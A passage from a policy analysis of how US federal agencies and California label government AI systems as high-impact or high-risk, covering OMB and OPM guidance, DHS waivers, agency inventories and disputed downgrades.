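The 2025 wording makes the presumption circular. In 2024, a manager who thought the benefits summaries significantly influenced eligibility decisions had to treat the tool as presumed rights-impacting, and only the Chief AI Officer could lift the presumption. In 2025, a manager who doubted that the summaries were a principal basis for those decisions could conclude that the presumption never applied, and write nothing down. OMB probably did not intend this, since it asks for written notice whenever an official decides that a use in a listed category is not high-impact, and agencies did file such notices. But the 110 rebuttals may well understate how often the "principal basis" test kept a system out of the upper tier.

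OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several. Brookings and others quote the phrase as "the principal basis", and a manager who remembers it that way will ask whether the software outweighs everything else in the file, which is a much harder test to meet.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) conclude that the two memos cover largely the same AI. Although Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to the 2024 memo, the article mostly stresses what the new administration kept, including the yearly inventories, the Chief AI Officers and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems. It also notes that OMB took election infrastructure and a wide range of education uses off the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and removed the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to maintain ways to opt out.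 A federal claimant whose hospital letter went missing could now have a right to human review of an AI-enabled decision without learning that AI was involved.

Friedler and Selbst also explain that the criteria are loose because OMB has to write instructions for uses as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. No closed list could anticipate every use, which is probably the best argument for leaving the judgment to agencies. A body with a narrower remit can be more specific. In August 2026, for example, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

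### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies fill in the inventories themselves. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, OMB asks them to err on the side of inclusion but lets them report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including summarising long reports and transcribing meetings or interviews. Such a use needs its own entry only if the agency has already determined that it is high-impact. A summarising tool like the one in the benefits office could therefore be reported only in a general line about office software.

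The 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 uses from 41 agencies, 69 percent more than the year before. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, up from 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, but the share of uses in this upper tier fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that agencies ruled out are a separate category.

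The shares differ widely between agencies. Some of the counts below are approximate because they are calculated from percentages that Brookings and FedScoop reported.

| Agency | AI uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | about 370 | about 220 | 59% |
| Justice | about 315 | about 115 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | about 55 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | nearly 450 | 2 | under 1% |
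| NASA | 425 | 1 | under 1% |
| All agencies | about 3,600 | 445 | 12.3% |

Three departments account for nearly nine in ten high-impact uses, and Veterans Affairs alone accounts for about half. The two agencies with the longest inventories have a combined total of three high-impact uses.

Some of this is because agencies use AI for different purposes. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact tools include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA's explanation is also plausible. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, partly because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. She said that NASA had completed an impact assessment for every use, and that three looked potentially high-impact at first but did not meet the criteria. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 because it began to report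 research uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide high-impact share would be about 14 percent, so NASA's reporting change explains more than a third of the apparent fall since 2024.

If agencies had kept the 110 ruled-out uses in the upper tier, the share would be about 15 percent. The difference is not a measure of the new memo's effect, because the 2024 figure also leaves out any uses that agencies had ruled out that year. The denominator is flawed too, since Commerce and a few other agencies did not include the high-impact category in their inventories.

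Mission explains HHS's low share less well. HHS is partly a research and grant-making department, and its systems are probably less risky than those of a hospital network. Still, Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services, and the department's only two high-impact entries are identity checks. All 89 may fall short of the definition, perhaps because they involve research or paperwork. That would be surprising, though, and Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that she was surprised, since the guidance names human health and safety as one of the things AI can affect. HHS's share was also low before the current memo. In 2024 it flagged four uses, although it had more AI uses than any other agency.

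Agencies also differ in how they assign the label. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 compliance plans from autumn 2025. An Energy Department working group wrote a checklist. Transportation had a review committee that advised its Chief AI Officer on safety and rights, and it required determinations to be recorded in a database. Labor used an impact assessment form. Several small agencies reported no high-impact uses and described only briefly how they would recognise one. Managers with the same tool could therefore face very different procedures depending on their agency. The plans do not show whether the more elaborate procedures produce better labels.

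### The same systems a year apart

Brookings avoided part of the case-mix problem by matching more than 1,000 individual uses across inventories by agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of these as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 they kept 175 of the 207, or 85 percent, in the upper tier and removed 32 from it. They also moved eight uses up, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

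If the sample was exactly 1,000, the 2024 and 2025 labels agree on 96 percent of uses, and kappa is about 0.87, compared with 0.25 for the mixed groups in the British police workshop. The two figures measure different things, because the police groups rated each tool independently, while an agency filling in its 2025 inventory already had its 2024 answer on file. An official who copied last year's label would produce perfect agreement without reading the criteria. The result is therefore good evidence that agencies tend to keep their labels, but much weaker evidence that another agency would have chosen the same ones.

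The match also misses the systems most likely to have changed tier. Of the 351 uses agencies flagged in 2024, 144 were not in the matched sample. Some had presumably ended. Others may have continued under a new name, and an agency that redesigns a tool or rethinks its purpose is also likely to rename it. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* noted that HHS's 2025 inventory had no unique identifiers, which makes its systems especially hard to trace from year to year.

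Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at Justice. Some of the downgraded tools use machine learning to sort threats at FBI field offices or to support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 2024 definitions contained the same test, so this reason alone does not explain the change. One possible explanation is that officials in 2024 labelled these tools because they significantly influenced a listed activity, and did not attempt a formal rebuttal. The narrower 2025 wording then no longer covered the tools. A different official may also have filled in the form, or the agency may have wanted a different answer. Brookings could not tell from the inventories which explanation was right.

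Even a correct label does little if the safeguards do not follow. OMB requires nine entries for each high-impact use, covering matters such as testing, independent review, training and appeals, and Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. A blank entry does not prove that nobody tested the system, and agencies still had until April 2026 to put the practices in place when they first posted their 2025 inventories around January. But because of these gaps, outsiders could not check whether the label had changed anything for most high-impact systems.

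### The refugee office's tools

None of the four uses that HHS flagged in 2024 appears as high-impact in 2025. Two of them belonged to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied children, including those officials have separated from their parents.

One tool, which the office uses with the data company Palantir, handles records of separated families. Customs and Border Protection must send the office certain facts about a separated child's parent or guardian. These arrive as a block of free text, sometimes with required facts missing, and staff used to track them manually and inconsistently. The tool extracts the facts and checks whether any are missing, so staff can request them sooner. The agency labelled the tool safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, explaining that it is "narrowly focused on extracting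 key data points" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.

There is a reasonable case for this, since software that fills in a table and prompts a follow-up request may well serve children better than haphazard manual records, and the entry doesn't describe the tool making any decision about a family. The case against it is that omissions can do harm even when nobody makes a decision. If the tool marks an incomplete notice as complete, staff may never ask for the missing details, and the office may then find it harder to trace a parent. OMB's description of AI risk includes a system that "silently declines to take an action" and AI that merely informs a decision. The high-impact definition is narrower, so this tool may fit the description but not the definition. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told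 FedScoop that the margin for error with these children is "extremely low".

The other tool deals with "notices of concern", the forms for reporting worries about the safety of children who have left the office's care. Hundreds arrive each day, and the office does not have enough staff to keep up. The 2024 entry, "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", described AI that would extract information from the forms and recommend which ones staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory has no entry with that title but has a very similar one, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", which mentions extraction and checks for completeness but not prioritisation. The agency ruled out the high-impact label in nearly the same words it used for the Palantir tool.

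If the office removed the ranking feature, the new label may be right, and the tier system may have helped produce a safer design. If the office removed only the sentence about ranking, the downgrade rests on a change in wording. A tool that still determines which report of possible abuse a short-staffed team reads first is hard to describe as anything but a principal basis for action. The inventory does not show which of these happened, and FedScoop could not confirm that the two entries describe the same system.

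The remaining two uses flagged in 2024 are for a programme that places health workers in underserved areas. One would have generative AI read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The other would review documents that determine which sites can employ the programme's members. Neither was in use yet, and HHS did not list either in 2025, even as presumed high-impact. It may have left out the essay scorer because the 2025 memo's list, unlike the 2024 one, does not include determining eligibility for student aid. However, the 2025 definition still covers access to education, and a score that eliminates applicants before a person reads their essays could easily be a principal basis for refusing them. An official who checked only the list would miss that the scorer could still meet the definition.

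FedScoop reported that HHS had decided at least 13 presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact. Noting that the department's published justifications were only two sentences long, Anex-Ries questioned whether it was interpreting "principal basis" faithfully or opportunistically. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that agencies do not publish enough of their analysis for anyone to check it. Friedler thinks the wording is at fault. She told FedScoop that high-impact AI usually works alongside a human process, so it "can be really hard to tell" whether its output is a principal basis. She suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer but would put many more systems in the upper tier.

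None of this establishes that HHS misclassified anything, as FedScoop noted in its reporting. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Judging the refugee office's labels would require knowing whether staff still read the original notices, how often the software misses something, and what happens when it does. A two-sentence justification includes none of this information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office chose a label carefully or for convenience.

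### Labels that disappeared around the deadline

Before the April 3, 2026 deadline, an agency whose high-impact system was not ready could finish the safeguards, stop using the system, or reclassify it as not high-impact. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found examples of all three.

Veterans Affairs filled in all nine safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. It also moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirements. Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. However, NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use, and the State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two.

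The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system. The Energy Department removed it from its only two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which freed them from the requirements. Those uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which are general-purpose office products. Unless the laboratory was using them for something unusual, the original label was probably over-classification and the deadline prompted a review, although the timing looks suspicious. It is more telling that a department with a working group and a checklist labeled the same products high-impact in its first 2025 inventory but not in April. The Energy Department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

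Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. It also downgraded a visa database search because, it said, the output was not a principal basis for any decision. It moved one airport screening tool into the upper tier. Agencies evidently revise labels in both directions, but most changes in the matched sample and in these updates were downward. Some asymmetry is to be expected, since the deadline applied only to systems with the label.

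### One pilot, two readings

Most of this evidence compares different systems, or one agency's answers at different times. A dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) comes closer to a direct test, because two sets of officials applied the same criteria to the same use. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an advisory about a pilot that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The inspector general's office believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers told the office that the pilot did not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

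The list of uses presumed to be high-impact supports the inspector general's position, since it includes both loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The managers could reply that a flag only starts an investigation and that a person decides what happens next, but FedScoop does not report their reasoning. As a small pilot, the project might have been exempt from the safeguards if the Chief AI Officer had certified it, but the exemption would not have changed its label.

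The case shows that the managers had little basis for their answer, though a single disagreement that an auditor picked out for criticism cannot show how often officials disagree. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, its AI governance board had not met, and the pilot was missing from its inventory. In April, it had been among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. Anyone who relied on the inventory would have concluded that the SBA had nothing risky to oversee, and would not have known about the pilot. The agency has since agreed to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

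## Federal hiring and Homeland Security: when senior officials settle the tier

Managers at the Small Business Administration had to work out for themselves what "a principal basis" meant. In two other federal cases, senior officials stepped in. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told every department how to apply that test to hiring software. The next month, a revised Department of Homeland Security directive took effect, letting one official set aside any of the department's AI rules. If decisions like these determine which systems get safeguards, the street-level account is at best incomplete.

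### Why OPM stepped in

OMB presumes that AI used to hire federal staff is high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, says in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that many agencies had gone further and assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He called them "overly cautious" and blamed their incentives. A human resources employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency, so "many people freeze". Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and the administration's target is 80.

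Starr describes over-classification as a street-level habit. A programme manager with a launch deadline has the opposite incentive from Starr's officials, because the manager gains from a lower tier. Whether an office over-classifies or under-classifies may depend on whether the person choosing the tier benefits from the tool.

His evidence is thin, though, because he cites conversations with agencies but gives no count of misclassified systems. He also seems to be describing offices that never adopted AI, which is a different problem from adopting it with needless safeguards.

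At least one hiring tool was labelled high-impact for good reason. In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE gave the tool that label but put it into use before its testing, impact assessment and independent review were finished, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). By July the department had retired it.

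### OPM's reasoning

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo from its director, Scott Kupor, argues as follows:

1. AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision and the decision significantly affects certain interests, including access to employment.
2. Hiring decisions clearly affect access to employment, so the label usually depends on whether the output is a principal basis.
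3. To find the basis of a decision, an agency should ask what in fact supplies its justification.
4. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own review supplies the justification.
5. The AI output is then generally not a principal basis, so the use is not high-impact. An official must document this for the agency's Chief AI Officer.

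This is consistent with OMB's rule that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. OPM says that a person's approval is not enough by itself to keep a use out of the high-impact tier, and calls its test "functional, not formal". An appendix lists common uses and describes when each would become high-impact.

| Use of AI | Typically not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements and position descriptions | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
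| Drafting interview questions and scoring criteria | The agency validates them against the job's real duties before use | The agency skips the validation or does not document it |
| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | An official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from it | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the documents |
| Recommending rejections and explaining matches | The official's reasons cite specific application material | The official merely restates the AI's reasons |
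| Scoring and ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the scores |
| Checking files before a final offer | The AI points out missing paperwork for staff to follow up | The output influences a candidate's ranking, rating or eligibility |

OPM also considers analyzing completed hiring to be generally not high-impact, but an agency that reuses the results to make a decision about an identifiable person must assess that use separately.

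The third step matters most because "basis" can mean two things. It can mean the reasons that justify a decision, which is how OPM reads it, or whatever led the official to decide that way. Suppose a summary plays down an applicant's military experience, and the official then rejects the applicant, citing only the résumé. The summary may have caused the rejection even though the résumé justifies it.

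OPM partly closes this gap. For applicant screening, it also requires that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone. An agency could check this by having a second official assess a sample of applications without seeing the AI output, then comparing the results. OPM asks for sampling to establish the tool's accuracy, but not for this comparison.

### The objection that an influential tool escapes

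In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology described the memo as generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact. For example, he said, an agency could use AI to assess and summarise job applicants and make recommendations about them without following any of the minimum risk management practices.

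OPM's best answer is that other rules still apply. Agencies must validate their selection criteria, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabled applicants, protect personal data and keep each hiring action auditable. They must also maintain a way to have adverse eligibility decisions reconsidered, although OPM notes that this creates no new right. These are real protections, but they do not replace the impact assessment, the review by someone outside the development team or the monitoring for harm that OMB requires for high-impact AI.

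Anex-Ries also pointed out that the label does not forbid a tool, as OPM also reminds agencies, so another remedy for excessive caution may be to make the label's requirements easier to meet. OMB already encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. OPM builds the hiring software USA Staffing and plans to add more AI features, so it could perhaps do much of the testing once, on behalf of every agency that uses them. Over-classification would then burden agencies less, and OPM would have less reason to argue about the label.

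### The same form, different reviews

The memo will probably make labels more uniform. OPM supplies model wording for the determination, with blanks for the tool and the workflow and a checkbox for each result. Two human resources offices that used to disagree about a résumé screener can now submit nearly identical forms.

Offices that submit the same form may review applications very differently. Suppose a vacancy draws 600 applicants and each full application takes ten minutes to read, for a total of 100 hours. Officials who decide from AI summaries in two minutes each need only 20 hours, but they save the other 80 by skipping OPM's independent review. An office that reads every application in full legitimately keeps the lower tier but saves little time, while another may save all 80 hours and claim the same tier.

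Some uses of AI could ease this conflict. Starr describes AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé, which could make a real review faster. Staff could also concentrate on the applicants the tool would reject, since OPM asks for particular care with those. But overloaded staff will be tempted to skip the reading. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

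OPM requires agencies to treat an AI use as high-impact if officials approve the output without checking the underlying record. This is hard to detect because the officials best placed to report it are the ones who have stopped reading the applications. OMB's mandatory monitoring would help, but it applies only to systems already labeled high-impact.

Audits are more promising. OPM says it will cover AI in its oversight of the hiring authority it delegates to agencies. For match explanations, it wants the file to include the selecting official's independent conclusion, so an auditor could compare that conclusion with the AI's explanation. If the two are nearly identical in file after file, the official probably did not do an independent review.

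Agencies still formally make the decision. OPM describes the memo as its own view, developed in consultation with OMB, and says OMB's memorandum prevails if the two conflict. In practice, a manager who chooses the lower tier can now cite the agency that is responsible for hiring policy, while one who chooses the upper tier for a similar tool has to explain why. Starr presents the memo as a "documented, defensible route" for staff who fear blame. It also exposes them to a new kind of blame, because when a label turns out to be wrong, the reason will usually be that they did not review properly. That would give senior officials the kind of cover Evans described.

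### Directive 139-08

At Homeland Security, the important change concerned exceptions to the rules in Directive 139-08, the department's internal policy on using and buying AI. The first version, from January 2025, replaced a 2023 policy statement, according to FedScoop. The revision took effect in September 2026, and the department released it quietly the following month.

Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the old and new versions of the department's AI directive are mostly alike. For example, both prohibit improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But the new version allows the department's Chief AI Officer to waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. The department also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections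 to ensuring that it complies with them.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He said the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, still called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", arguing that a capable officer could explain away any conflict.

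Every classification system needs some way to handle cases its drafters did not foresee, and OMB has a waiver clause too. The power at Homeland Security stands out because it comes with so few controls. The table compares it with OMB's rules for waivers and classification. The last column relies on Wilkinson's article and Bowman's reading of the directive.

| | Finding that a presumed use is not high-impact | OMB waiver | Waiver under the revised directive |
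|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The minimum practices do not apply | The system stays high-impact, but the agency may skip specified practices | The department may set aside any requirement or prohibition in the directive |
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official" | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The Chief AI Officer |
| Grounds | The use does not meet the definition | A written risk assessment finds that the practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Consistency with law, regulation and government-wide policy |
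| Who checks it | The Chief AI Officer, at any time | OMB receives the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days | No independent privacy or civil rights review |
| Who can see it | The Chief AI Officer, OMB on request, and the public in summary | OMB, and the public in summary | No notice to Congress or the public |
| When it ends | No fixed date | The officer must recertify it every year and can revoke it | No expiry date |

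An exception made through an OMB waiver is better documented than one made by classifying a system as not high-impact. Classification takes the system out of the rule's coverage, but a waived system stays on the high-impact list, with a record of which safeguard is missing and why.

The publication rules also treat determinations and waivers differently. OMB asks agencies to publish a summary of each, but its later guidance set a reporting form and a deadline only for waivers. An agency that withholds a system from its public inventory must still publish how many systems have waivers. The guidance does not ask for a count of withheld systems that the agency ruled out of the upper tier.

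The directive's waivers must comply with government-wide policy, so Homeland Security presumably still has to follow OMB's procedure before it drops one of OMB's safeguards. The new power therefore matters most for the department's own rules, such as the surveillance prohibition. At OPM, by comparison, a board that includes the General Counsel and the senior privacy official evaluates waiver requests.

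The prohibition is relevant to a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September. According to Wilkinson, the services would enable ICE to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour in advance. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's information office will assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. Wilkinson does not mention any waiver of the prohibition, so the criticism concerns what the officer could do.

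### Homeland Security's inventory and its critics

According to FedScoop, the inventory that Homeland Security published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not. The department had ruled out another 46 that OMB presumes are high-impact. Leaving out the 108, it had rebutted the presumption for 46 of 97 uses, or 47 percent. For the whole government, which had 110 rebuttals and 445 high-impact uses, the same calculation gives 20 percent.

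That gap is suspicious but not conclusive. Homeland Security does more law enforcement and identity checking than most agencies, so more of its supporting tools fall near OMB's listed categories. Its rate would also look high if it recorded every rebuttal while other agencies decided the presumption never applied and recorded nothing.

The department did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment in January or July, so its position appears mainly in the inventory. For most of the 46 uses, the department says that the technology supports decisions but is not a principal basis for them. One of these uses is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. The department says that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", but an address could determine where an officer goes to find someone to deport.

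Emily Froude disputes this reasoning in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She is an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward but wrote in a personal capacity. Her example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents. The department says that the system does no more than signal when something it has learned to recognise is there. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts dictate where they go, and that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant.

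Her first point is strong. If nobody else is watching that stretch of desert, it is hard to deny that the alert is a principal basis for sending agents there. Her second is more debatable, because the department could argue that the significant decision comes later, when an agent questions or arrests someone. She also argues that people cannot "unsee" an AI output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do next. That would make nearly every AI tool in a sensitive field high-impact, and OMB's test would do little to distinguish among them. The claim that the department has declined to label its immigration enforcement tools high-impact is also not quite right, because Mobile Fortify, the app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, has that label in the January inventory.

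Labelling a tool high-impact did not always mean that its safeguards were in place. Mobile Fortify had been in use since May 2025, but in January ICE still had no appeal process for it and had not finished its impact assessment. FedScoop found that in July the department moved a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status without giving a reason and deleted its safeguard entries. OMB requires those entries only for fully deployed high-impact systems, so changing a system's listed stage can reduce its public record even though its tier stays the same.

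In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The unexplained July changes support that criticism, but the department also made improvements. The January inventory had listed ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July the department corrected the entry to show that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, and described its vendor, risks and safeguards.

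The inventory presents the tier labels as determinations by the Chief AI Officer. But Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that it shows "the variability in who's filling these out", and Bowman suspected that several people were checking the entries in different ways. If they are right, the entries are uneven because staff in the department's component agencies supply descriptions and reasons that vary in quality, and the central office approves them without making them consistent.

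### Which decisions were local

OPM's senior officials decided how agencies should read the "principal basis" test for hiring software. An agency official still signs each determination, but mostly to confirm that the office's workflow matches OPM's description. This counts against the claim that local staff set the tier. However, OPM could not decide whether staff read the applications. Those staff work under the time pressure Lipsky described, and the label is accurate only if they do the reading that OPM's description assumes.

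Homeland Security's waiver power is even more centralised. Senior officials created it and only the Chief AI Officer can use it, so a safeguard can be removed without front-line staff misreading anything. Responsibility for the inventory labels is less clear, because they carry the Chief AI Officer's authority but seem to depend on what the component agencies write. Border agents decide what to do when they reach a place a tower has flagged, but the software has already influenced where they look.

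The next annual inventories will provide a partial test of OPM's influence. If its memo is as influential as it appears, agencies that used to label résumé screeners high-impact should start classifying them as not high-impact, in similar words and at about the same time.

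## California's inventory: from no high-risk systems to six

When federal agencies struggled with the high-impact test, OPM told them how to interpret it for hiring. California's Department of Technology runs the state's inventory of high-risk systems but lets each agency interpret the definition of high risk. In the first of its two published inventories, from January 2025, no agency reported a high-risk system. In the second, from June 2026, three agencies reported six that were in use. The definition had not changed, and the prison service had been using one of the six for at least a decade.

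### A wide definition with light consequences

The inventory exists because of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), known as AB 302. It covers high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system has to pass two tests:

- **It is an automated decision system.** It uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. That output assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies). Spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and "other compilation of data" do not count.
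- **It is high-risk.** The decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

"Assist or replace" takes in far more than OMB's "a principal basis". A fraud score that a caseworker weighs alongside ten other facts assists the decision, even if nobody would call it a principal basis. The harder term is "simplified output". The half-page summary in the invented benefits office plainly assists a decision about eligibility, but it is not a score, a classification or, unless the designer adds one, a recommendation. Two careful officials could still disagree about it. (A real county would not have to answer, because AB 302 applies only to state agencies. It also leaves out the courts, the Legislature and the University of California.)

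California's high-risk label requires much less of agencies than the federal one. For each high-risk system, the inventory must describe the decisions it supports, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and the measures "in place, if any" against errors and bias. An agency with no such measures can report that and keep using the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, explains that the goal was simply transparency before the Legislature regulated these systems further.

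Legislators told the Department of Technology to compile the inventory and did not mention the agencies' own technology chiefs. In practice, these agency information officers and chief information officers identify the systems and apply the definition. The department calls this a "federated governance model", in which it offers guidance and each agency makes its own determinations.

Agencies have little guidance on interpreting the law. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, a list of questions and answers for agencies, tells anyone who needs help with interpretation to "contact your legal counsel." It also gives three worked examples: software that recommends approving or denying benefits, software that ranks job applicants, and software that identifies suspects for arrest warrants. In all three, staff rely on one output to decide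 about one person, so an official whose tool contributes to a wider judgment would learn little from them.

### The answer in 2025: none

For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 replied and that none had a high-risk system. The department sent weekly reminders and planned to have executives contact the six agencies that had not replied, but it described no check on the answers it received. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, later requested the underlying records. In a guest commentary, CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), they write that they received one spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside each agency. An agency that answered that heading literally would have been denying that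 it used any automated decision system, high-risk or not.

Reporters at CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation that covers state government, found the result hard to believe because they knew of two systems. The prison service used software called COMPAS to score most inmates on their likelihood of reoffending, and earlier reporting had described it as racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had a fraud detection tool from Thomson Reuters.

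The fraud tool had already caused large-scale harm. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature, the employment department hired a consultant in December 2020 to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning. It later confirmed that 600,000 were legitimate, but those claimants had gone without payments for several weeks. Some news accounts mistakenly give 600,000 as the total number of paused claims.

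When CalMatters (2025) asked whether the tool was still in use, the employment department refused to say, because an answer might help criminals. However, the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a report to legislators, credits the Thomson Reuters tool with preventing 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims, worth $19.3 million, between January and September 2024. Agencies had to answer the inventory survey by the end of August 2024 and to include anything they had used in the past year.

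There are innocent explanations. An official might have read AB 302's list of six areas as complete and seen that unemployment benefits were not on it. But the law introduces the list with "including", which means other areas can count, and the technology department's guidance uses a benefits system as its first example. The official might also have reasoned that a fraud flag only leads to a request for documents. That argument is respectable under the federal test but weak under AB 302, which covers tools that merely assist decisions.

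The employment department has also read a term narrowly when reporting to the Legislature. During the pandemic, lawmakers asked how many claimants it had found ineligible. It reported 705,000 denials and disqualifications, although it had disqualified 3.4 million claims under a single procedural rule. The department told the Legislative Analyst's Office that it had taken "found ineligible" to exclude disqualifications on procedural grounds. This shows how much a narrow reading can lower a reported count, though it does not prove that the department read "high-risk" the same way.

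Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. He said that even when the technology department knew of a contract, it did not know whether or how an agency was using the product. Porat could not fully explain why legislative staff had estimated that assessing automated systems under a proposed bill with a similar definition would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems that did not yet meet the definition, although AB 302 also covers proposed systems.

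### The answer in 2026: six in use

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026, about five months after the legal deadline. The department surveyed 182 agencies, and 175 replied. Of the other seven, another agency's answer covered four, one no longer existed, and two fell outside the law. Four agencies reported a total of eight systems.

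| Agency | System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | COMPAS | Scores needs such as drug treatment and recommends a rehabilitation plan | In use |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release | In use |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | Parole violation and discharge tool | Recommends a response to parole violations, and whether to end someone's parole | In use |
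| California State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in online exams | In use |
| California State University | Turnitin AI detector | Estimates whether a student's essay came from AI | In use |
| Employment Development | Thomson Reuters fraud tool | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
| Cannabis Control | Product image analyser | Checks whether packaging might attract children | In development |
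| California State University | Customised GPT for job applications | Helped identify applicants who met the minimum qualifications | Discontinued in October 2025 |

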